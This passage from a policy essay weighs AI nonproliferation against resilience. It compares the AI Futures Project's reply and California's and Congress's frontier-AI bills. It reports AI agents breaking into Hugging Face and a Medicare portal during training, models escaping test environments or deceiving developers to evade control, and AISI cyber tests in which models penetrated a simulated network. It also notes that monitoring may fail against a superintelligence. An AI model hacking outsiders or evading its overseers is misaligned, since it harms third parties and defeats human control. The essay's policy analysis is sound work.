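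Nonproliferation also creates single points of failure. In the 2000s, computer worms could spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. If hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on a few licensed models, a flaw in one model could expose thousands of organisations at once. And a country that relied on keeping a model secret would be badly prepared if someone stole it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences against misuse outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a request for marketing from one for phishing, which tricks people into giving up their passwords. Email filters and secure browsers can stop a phishing attack whoever wrote the message. Similarly, companies that sell biological materials can screen their customers.

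This argument is convincing for a single email, but the company that runs a closed model can see more than one request. It might notice that one user had requested 10,000 such emails to employees of the same bank. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that closed models may be easier to monitor.

### Speculative risks, probabilities and freedom

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. If an analyst gives nuclear war a 10 per cent chance in the next decade, by contrast, no measurement is likely to settle whether it will happen, because much depends on events that haven't happened yet. Narayanan and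 Kapoor consider a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that organisations test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. The 2026 break-ins partly support this, since OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards. But its models attacked Hugging Face and the Medicare portal during training and testing, so they harmed outsiders at the stage that is supposed to screen out unsafe systems.

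Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing policy on estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and poker players can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither records of similar events nor a precise model, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates can differ by orders of magnitude.

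In the invented example that weighed central control against tyranny, control cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 2 per cent, so it was worthwhile only if the added danger of tyranny amounted to less than 8 percentage points. A forecaster who put the initial chance at 0.1 per cent, and expected control to reduce it by the same proportion, would set the limit at 0.08 points. That forecaster could agree about everything else with one who started at 10 per cent and still reach the opposite conclusion about control.

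Policymakers who refuse to estimate the probability of catastrophe still make a judgement about it, however. A government that allows open-weight models is acting as if that probability were low enough to accept.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that nonproliferation lacks legitimacy, because a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to develop a model limits freedom in this way, while paying for better defences does not. They think this objection explains much of the principled opposition to California's AI safety bill in 2024.

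This principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction, whereas strong precaution, as Sachs defends it, puts the burden on whoever wants to go ahead. Liberals could disagree about which is right. A person who believes a new model might kill them has not agreed to its release, and could reasonably reject the developer's confidence that it is safe. The principle works best when the people who take a risk bear most of it themselves, which isn't true of a risk of extinction.

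### Which measures help on any view?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the disagreement about superintelligence to last, so they look for policies that would still be useful, or at least harmless, if their own view were wrong. They sort resilience measures into four groups.

| Purpose | Examples | If AI becomes superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the foundations of democracy | A free press, fair labour markets | Still meant to help |
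| Build knowledge and capacity | Research on AI risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government | Still meant to help |
| Defend against particular dangers | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers | Still meant to help |
| Spread AI and authority more widely | Open models, competition, several regulators | May make the AI harder to control |

Only the resilience measures that spread AI and authority conflict with containing a superintelligence. People can support most of the others without agreeing on whether AI threatens extinction. For example, a duty to report incidents would help officials learn about a biased hiring program or an agent that had escaped its test environment. Gruetzemacher, who studies how to respond if people lose control of AI, likewise calls resilience "politically tractable and immediately actionable" in *AI Loss of Control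 Incident Management* (2026).

For now, Narayanan and Kapoor would also cautiously spread AI more widely, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. But some of these measures, such as having separate regulators that a legislature could later merge, are much easier to reverse than the release of a model that thousands of people have downloaded, which can't be recalled. Open release therefore needs a stronger justification than the other measures, and a government that wanted to be able to change course could encourage competition between closed models first.

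Polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities share the work of regulation, is easier to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor would ideally have regulators compete with one another. Their example is self-driving cars in the United States, which federal, state and local authorities all helped to regulate. These authorities set standards, gathered evidence and could revoke a company's licence. Narayanan and Kapoor think losing its licence was a big reason Cruise fell behind Waymo, which had a better safety record. The example shows that licensing doesn't have to be centralised, although these licences covered using the cars on public roads, not developing the software.

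Competition between regulators may work less well for AI models. A car company that wants passengers in San Francisco has to satisfy the authorities there, but a developer can train a model in one country and offer it in many others. The developer could choose the most lenient regulator, which is the forum shopping that Cihon and colleagues describe in international agreements. Several authorities can safely share responsibility for regulation if each controls something the developer can't move, such as access to the hospitals in its jurisdiction.

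### When is government action extraordinary?

In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI's economic effects might be slow, but argued that its unpredictable dangers justified extraordinary regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan answered in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They acknowledge that the slow adoption they predict doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its working habits.

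They judge how extraordinary an intervention is by three marks:

- **It is precautionary.** The government restricts an activity because of harm that it expects, without evidence that the harm has occurred, and especially when less restrictive alternatives exist.
- **It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm.** A limit on releasing a model falls on the company that made it and on its honest users, as well as on the criminals who would misuse it.
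- **It bypasses normal government.** Officials use emergency declarations or executive orders that avoid democratic checks.

The more of these marks an intervention has, the better its justification must be. A licensing law debated and passed by Congress could be precautionary and restrict toolmakers, but it wouldn't bypass normal government. A president who imposed the same rule by decree would need a stronger case. This resembles securitisation, except that Kapoor and Narayanan make it a matter of degree. They place chip export controls and voluntary government testing before release fairly low on the scale. Such testing was only a rumour when they wrote, but it became US policy in June 2026.

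Kapoor and Narayanan warn that stricter controls on AI would be hard to limit. Even preventing the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. That effort was at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is so hard to obtain. They see no equivalent for AI, so they expect controls to become less effective and governments to keep adding new ones. They want anyone who supports extraordinary intervention to say where it would stop, and ask whether it would include approval for every model or limits on researchers' movements between countries.

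Computer chips are a partial equivalent, though, because training a leading model takes many of them, and running one can take more than a home computer. The open-weight model Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Even at half a byte each, those parameters would take up 1,400 gigabytes, which is more than the 1,280 gigabytes of memory in 16 H100 chips, the largest group that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. But a criminal could rent a larger server, or steal time on someone else's, much more easily than they could obtain enriched uranium.

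Encryption is the comparison that most favours Kapoor and Narayanan. The US government tried for years to keep strong encryption from civilians, a case the Internet Governance Project also cites, and even criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive decisions later reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But encryption mainly protects its users, while a model that finds flaws in computer networks is useful to both attackers and defenders. They also admit that Americans have sometimes accepted greater government power over a new technology, as when the country expanded federal surveillance after terrorists began to use dynamite.

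"AI as Normal Technology" explains why governments prefer restrictions without appealing to extinction risk. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government finds difficult. The president and the executive agencies can impose restrictions without a new law, for example by invoking the Defense Production Act. Restrictions are also morally satisfying, because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk. If this is right, a government might centralise control even if its officials never thought about existential risk, because issuing an order to five companies is easier than running a programme for thousands of hospitals and schools.

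Kapoor and Narayanan offer this as a suspicion, without comparing cases. It also counts against their own proposal, which depends on competent government and is therefore risky in a country where, by their account, government often isn't competent. They reply that the United States will need to repair its normal policymaking anyway, for AI and for later technologies.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

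In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and the result to be far more capable than anything Narayanan and Kapoor consider. It disputes six of their claims: that AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that control is enough without alignment, that governments can give "speculative" risks low priority, and that governments needn't prepare for distant risks.

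The speed at which AI spreads matters for policy because it determines how much time governments have. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety problems slow the spread of AI in high-stakes work, and cite a tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. The AI Futures Project answers that doctors didn't wait for their hospitals, citing a study in which 76 per cent of them had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. It also expects the boldest users, above all AI companies, governments and armed forces, to set the pace. Its example is the social network X, which released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok, that then called itself "MechaHitler". This is a good reason not to rely on every developer's caution, but it is weak evidence of how quickly AI will spread in high-stakes work such as running a power station.

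**Superintelligence.** Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, and that people using AI will keep up with AI. The AI Futures Project replies that size can't be measured on a single scale either, yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. This dispute matters less for policy than it seems, because governments need to know whether an AI could gain power that people can't take back, and a system could do that without exceeding humans at everything.

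The group values monitoring and other controls for an early period, while AI is roughly as capable as people, but thinks they will fail later. It borrows an analogy from the computer scientist James Mickens, who wrote that a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals but not from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency. Spy agencies have good computer security and still check whether their own employees are working for the enemy. A society facing a hostile superintelligence would likewise need to know which side its own AI was on.

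This is the group's best argument, and it weakens the case for encouraging defenders to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor support that measure, which is meant to help whichever view of AI risk is right. But if the AI were badly misaligned, every hospital that installed it would have given an attacker access to its network. Alignment is therefore part of resilience, unless defenders use only AI that is too weak to be dangerous.

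The AI Futures Project denies that nuclear war and AI catastrophe are different kinds of risk. Forecasters disagree about the chance of nuclear war, as they do about AI catastrophe. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16 per cent and a quarter were above 40 per cent. In another exchange, two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) also argues that the risk from AI resembles the risk of nuclear war more than that of an asteroid impact, but suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right for the opposite reason. Because AI is so unusual, slowing down defenders while attackers kept improving would be especially dangerous.

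The AI Futures Project compares dismissing speculative risks to dismissing the threat of a COVID-19 pandemic in early March 2020, as some people did because predicting one required unproven assumptions. The comparison is only partly fair, because Narayanan and Kapoor want more research, monitoring and early warning, which would have been useful in March 2020. But they oppose restrictions until the evidence is stronger, and waiting for that evidence can be too late when cases of a virus double every few days.

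Even if transformative AI is 50 years away, the group says, people should prepare now. It points to antibiotics, which earlier generations used so freely that some bacteria now resist almost all of them. This argument supports research and stronger institutions more than strict controls, because rules written 50 years early would probably target the wrong technology.

The group also denies that one must choose between containing AI and spreading power. It prefers rules for large companies and treaties between countries over a ban on open models that leaves those companies alone. It thinks these rules and treaties would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment. This answers the charge that nonproliferation protects a few rich firms, but a treaty still has to give its enforcers power, as MIRI's draft shows.

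The AI Futures Project responds to the claim that wider access makes society more adaptable by asking whether a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The banks are easier to control, but a large bank's failure would do more damage than a cryptocurrency's. Which system is better therefore depends on whether the government is trying to block a customer or survive a collapse.

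Still, the group calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". Both sides support transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and international cooperation. They disagree mainly about which risks to accept when these measures aren't enough.

### How long is the delay?

The AI Futures Project expected companies' closed models to become dangerous long before open ones, so it was content to focus on the companies. By late 2026, open models were not far behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar estimate by Mozilla.

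Such figures change with every release. In October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's model 55 points, compared with 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot had not yet released its model's parameters.

The lag is longer for hacking. Epoch AI, a research group, put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Moonshot may have helped preserve that gap. According to Maier, the company measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws, and deliberately reduced it before releasing the parameters. Narayanan and Kapoor class the removal of such abilities as nonproliferation, but in this case a developer of open models did it. Someone who downloads the model may be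 able to train the ability back in, but that takes skill and time.

On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results that show what the delay is holding back. Its test, Zero Energy, simulates a company's computer network. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike earlier test networks, it contained no deliberate weakness for the models to find, so they had to discover their own way in.

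| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A model first completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The new test was still easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

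OpenAI can keep the safeguards on for its customers and close the accounts of people who try to get round them. The developer of an open-weight model with the same ability could do neither. Control by the developer may therefore be more useful than Narayanan and Kapoor allow, while the model stays closed.

*AI as Normal Technology* claims that AI tends to help defenders more than attackers, but the evidence is mixed. It points out that for years automated tools have found flaws faster than people could, and that defenders used the same tools to fix them. In 2026 AI helped to find and fix flaws at record speed. The developers of the Linux operating system's core patched more than a thousand in one month, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. But in September Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre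 (NCSC) warned that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

If organisations take years to adapt to new technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, their defences will take years too, and attackers don't have the same delay. A software company can publish a repair within hours, but a hospital still has to install it, perhaps on equipment that it can't switch off while patients need it.

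By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to hacking software combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI services. A ban on open models would therefore have closed only one of the two routes. None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited was new, and ordinary good practice would have removed many of them, which strongly supports resilience. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames years of "tech on the cheap" and calls for urgent investment in resilience.

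Zero Energy suggests that good practice may soon not be enough. Constantin reports that the network used many recommended defences, and the Astra models still got through every time. An organisation would also need people or software that could notice an intruder and respond, and backups to recover quickly.

The case for nonproliferation is weaker if open models lag closed ones by only a few months, because a government has to accept lasting drawbacks for a temporary delay. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, anyone could download a model of similar ability by May or June 2027. Rules that applied only to closed models couldn't prevent this. Extending the delay much further would require restrictions on open models in every country that could produce them, including China.

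The same short lag is also a problem for resilience, because defenders have only that long to prepare. Suppose a group of hospitals needs 18 months to replace its old systems. With a six-month lag, the hospitals would be exposed for a year. Export controls that added three months to the lag would cut the exposure to nine months. Government help that let the hospitals finish three months sooner would cut it by the same amount, and the new systems would also give some protection against human hackers. Both measures together would cut the exposure to six months.

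Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access may help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. The case for a temporary head start is much stronger than the case for permanent control, because the government could let hospitals, banks and software companies use a new model first and end the restriction on a fixed date. But if officials spent that time only on guarding the model, the hospitals would be just as exposed when an open version arrived.

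Giving defenders a head start makes sense for dangers they can learn to fix. With a superintelligence that no one could control, six months would help only if researchers worked out how to align it in that time, and no government could take back its parameters once they were public.

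## Laws aimed at catastrophic risk: California's two bills and the 2026 proposals in Congress

In 2024 California's legislature tried to stop dangerous models before their release by making the developers of the largest models responsible for preventing catastrophes. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, SB 1047, and one of its co-sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction. If fear of extinction pushes lawmakers towards central control, it should have done so in SB 1047. A year later Wiener wrote a second bill, SB 53, which addressed much the same dangers but gave the state far less power.

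### SB 1047: liability and audits

In its final form, SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The computing threshold is about five times what *AI 2027* estimates was used to train GPT-4, and 100 times the level above which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. Few universities or start-ups could have afforded to train a covered model. Anyone who trained a covered model further, using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million, would have taken over responsibility for the result.

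The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that did something criminal with little human supervision. Before training a model, a developer needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer had to test it and take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, and could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the bill protected employees who reported dangers.

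Each developer would have decided for itself whether to release a model, without needing the state's permission, and the attorney general could have sued if that decision was careless. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the penalty could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

Earlier versions of the bill gave the state more control. They would have created a Frontier Model Division, a new regulator that could charge developers fees, and required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. In August 2024 legislators removed both provisions but kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would approve rules on audits and on which models the law covered. They also barred the attorney general from seeking penalties unless a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Anthropic had asked for several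 of these changes. The amended bill still aimed at the same catastrophes, but it gave the courts much of the power the regulator would have had.

Opponents worried most about open-weight models, because people who download one can often train away its safeguards cheaply. Under SB 1047, the original developer would have remained responsible for a modified copy until somebody spent $10 million changing it. The developer would have been liable only for failing to take reasonable care, but nobody knew what a court would consider reasonable for a model that strangers could retrain. Critics expected cautious companies to keep their weights private, so the bill might have concentrated control of powerful AI even though it did not mention market structure.

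Legislators answered part of this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer still controlled. Meta's largest open model in 2024, Llama 3.1, also fell below the threshold. It took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well under half the limit, but a successor could easily have crossed it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before it acted, which is the weak form of precaution. But he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill made no distinction based on where people used a model, and applied strict standards to even the simplest tasks if a large model performed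 them.

The objection about size is good. At the rate of progress MIRI's researchers cite, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. But the law Newsom signed exactly a year later uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the size rule alone probably didn't decide the veto. Technology companies and several of California's Democrats in Congress had also pressed him to reject SB 1047, and they objected to its liability provisions at least as much as to the threshold.

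### SB 53: publish a plan and follow it

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

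A bad train crash can kill 50 people, so a legislator could vote for this definition without having any opinion about AGI. The definition also covers only a "single incident". If a faulty model caused 200 separate accidents costing $10 million each, the law would not treat the $2 billion in damage as a catastrophe. New York's law has the same limit, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

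SB 53 places some duties on anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Every developer the law covers must publish a report when it releases a new model, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

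Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who work on these risks and report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

SB 53 does not let any official stop a release or order a company to write a stricter framework. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than a day's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. According to TechBriefly (2025), Newsom said the law would protect communities while the industry continued to thrive.

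The law took effect in January 2026, a few months before OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers. It probably didn't require OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, because it counts a loss of control as an incident only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Even if the law had applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to officials in California, which would have shortened its delay by only about 11 days.

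Other states chose a similar approach. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills had moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. By October 2026 California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

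### Three proposals in Congress

Federal proposals became stricter during 2026. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Government-licensed private firms, known as independent verification organisations, would have checked the most powerful models. They would have reported at least twice a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of the draft, explains that a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a product if a verifier found it too dangerous.

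On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. This version let the Commerce Department suspend a model's development or deployment without waiting for a court, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. It also required reports of more incidents than SB 53 does. In the summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt, so the Medicare breach would have been more likely to qualify.

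Trahan later revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. Two more proposals followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Maloy is a Republican, which made SAFE the only bipartisan proposal. None of the three was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the AI policy newsletter Transformer, and found that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department but use it differently.

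| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a developer need permission before release? | No | Yes | No, but the model must meet government standards |
| Who evaluates the model? | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
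| Do stronger state laws survive? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under MONITOR, a model stays unreleased if officials do nothing, so a slow or understaffed regulator would delay every developer. SAFE allows the release of any model that meets the standards unless the Commerce Secretary steps in, so the same regulator might let a dangerous one through. Hashim and colleagues note that MONITOR would in effect put into law the control over releases that the Trump administration already exercised without new legislation.

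The revised FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers because it contains no binding federal safety standards. Its blocking power could still do harm, because the lack of a standard gives officials more discretion over which models to block. It also leaves developers with less guidance on how to design a model that won't be blocked, and less basis for challenging a block in court. The limits on this power would therefore depend largely on how courts reviewed decisions to block.

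The choice of evaluator also affects who holds power. The Washington Examiner piece defends private verifiers on the grounds that nobody yet has tests that can show a powerful model is safe, and that the science needs to develop fast. Several competing firms might well invent better tests than one agency. But if developers could choose their verifiers, a verifier that failed too many models might lose customers. SAFE avoids this by sending in government staff, like the resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Its evaluators would test a model both before the company used it internally and before release.

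Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, mainly because it covers AI development. Under the bill, CAISI could make companies accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the computing and other resources that go into a model, and keep a set level of human oversight. It might, for instance, forbid a company to use more than twice as much computing for its next model as for its last. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models took against outsiders, so an organisation in Hugging Face's position could seek compensation even if nobody at the developer had intended an attack.

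Most of SAFE would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would start almost at once. For over a year, the government would have its most forceful power without the standards and evaluators that are supposed to inform its use. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and the bill will include due process. How much these limits protect developers depends on wording that the sponsors were still revising.

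### States against Washington

As the federal proposals gave the government more power over companies, they overrode less state law. The June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thought its override was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good. The July bill would override only new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. By December all three proposals let states set stricter rules, and Jacobs described SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling".

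Overriding state law centralises authority by moving decisions from 50 legislatures to one, but fear of catastrophe was not the main reason for attempting it. Bullock recalls that the White House spent months dismissing concerns about the national security risks of AI while trying to override state AI safety laws. The push to centralise came from the people least worried about catastrophe, while many of the most worried wanted to leave authority with the states.

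If a developer had to satisfy federal, California and New York regulators, and one of them was too lenient through error or corruption, the public would suffer less damage because the others could still impose restrictions. But state laws don't help a developer or its customers if the federal regulator is too strict, because a state can't let a company release a model that the Commerce Department has blocked.

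### From disclosure to prior approval

The five measures can be put in order by how much control each gives the government over a release.

| Main instrument | Measure | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | SB 53 | Penalise a company that hides information or breaks its own published framework |
| Liability and outside audit | SB 1047 | Sue a company that fails to take reasonable care |
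| Outside audit and a power to block | FRONTIER Act (revised) | Stop a dangerous model |
| Binding standards and a power to block | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Set the standards, test models inside the company and stop a dangerous one |
| Prior approval | MONITOR Act | Keep every covered model off the market until it approves |

The middle of the ranking is debatable. SB 1047 would have imposed a binding duty of care, which the revised FRONTIER Act would not, but FRONTIER would let officials block a model themselves, while SB 1047 would have required them to go to court. Ranking the bills by how early the government can intervene would put SAFE above MONITOR, because SAFE's limits on capability growth would apply long before a release.

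Legislators worried about catastrophe thus produced measures ranging from a duty to publish documents to a licensing requirement. The two Californian bills are the best comparison, because the same senator wrote both for the same state to address similar dangers. His concern had changed little in the year between them, but the veto and the opposition to liability had changed what he could get signed.

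These measures only partly fit the theory that the existential-risk frame favours centralised control. Critics of the frame could point out that neither Californian bill mentions extinction in its definition of harm, and that the senator who proposed licensing uses the most alarming language. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that he had heard about "the existential threat to humankind" for years. But Jacobs spoke of public safety, critical infrastructure and national security, and her draft goes further than Schiff's bill in controlling how companies develop AI. A proposal for licensing also doesn't require a fear of extinction. In 2023 the Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that developed models like GPT-4 or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

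So the frame does not determine how much power a law gives the government. It could still make strong powers more likely, and five measures from two legislatures are too few to rule that out.

### Are light laws a first step?

A sceptic of the frame might reply that SB 53 is light only because it came first, and that once a law has defined catastrophic risk and named an office to deal with it, legislators can add duties and later licensing. Some campaigners hope for this expansion. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* calls a 2025 bill to set up federal testing of advanced AI "A Great First Step", and looks ahead to a permanent framework that would probably oversee systems still in development.

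The order of events only partly fits this reply, because strong proposals came before weak ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that OpenAI was openly calling for the licensing of powerful models in 2023 and describes how agreement later formed around published safety frameworks. California moved from liability to disclosure. Members of Congress then proposed licensing again, although Congress had not first passed a light law on frontier models.

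Events explain the return to stronger proposals at least as well. Bullock dates the shift in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, which he co-sponsors (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Beyer also cited recent incidents when he released the outline of SAFE. The Hugging Face attack came to light because the company announced it, not because of SB 53, and the company would presumably have announced it even if California had passed no law.

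Still, a light-touch law can make a stricter one easier to write. The July FRONTIER Act used SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and closely followed its clause on models that deceive their developers. Legislators who wanted a licensing system could borrow the same definitions and change only what happens to a company that meets them.

A light law might also forestall stronger regulation, by satisfying voters or giving companies a reason to say that the problem is solved. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that this could happen if Congress passed a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers. The draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. SB 53 may have had this effect in California, since it let Newsom sign a law on catastrophic risk without accepting the liability in SB 1047.

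The next few years should provide better evidence. If light laws lead to heavy ones, we should see California, New York and Illinois tighten their rules sooner than similar states that have none, even in years without a major incident. We should also see their legislators cite what they learned from companies' reports, and the offices that receive those reports ask for more power. If incidents lead to heavy laws, states with and without a light law should react at about the same time, soon after an incident. If light laws take the place of heavy ones, opponents of a stricter bill will cite the existing law as a reason to vote against it.

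## US federal control over model releases in 2026

The Commerce Department used a 2018 law to withdraw two AI models from public use while members of Congress were debating whether it should have the power to block models. President Donald Trump had promised to free the industry from regulation, but by October Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, was describing a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had never published the framework behind this system, so the public didn't know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether developers could share their models with foreign governments.

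Trump calls the fear that AI could destroy humanity a hoax, so his administration is a good test of whether centralised control depends on the existential-risk frame.

### From a contract dispute to an export order

The administration's first fight with a leading developer was over a contract to supply AI for the Defense Department's classified systems. Anthropic tried to negotiate the terms early in 2026, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* explains that the department designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and the case was still ongoing in the summer.

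The label didn't stop Anthropic from releasing models to the public. But OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic, and Conner is sure OpenAI took note of what happened to its rival.

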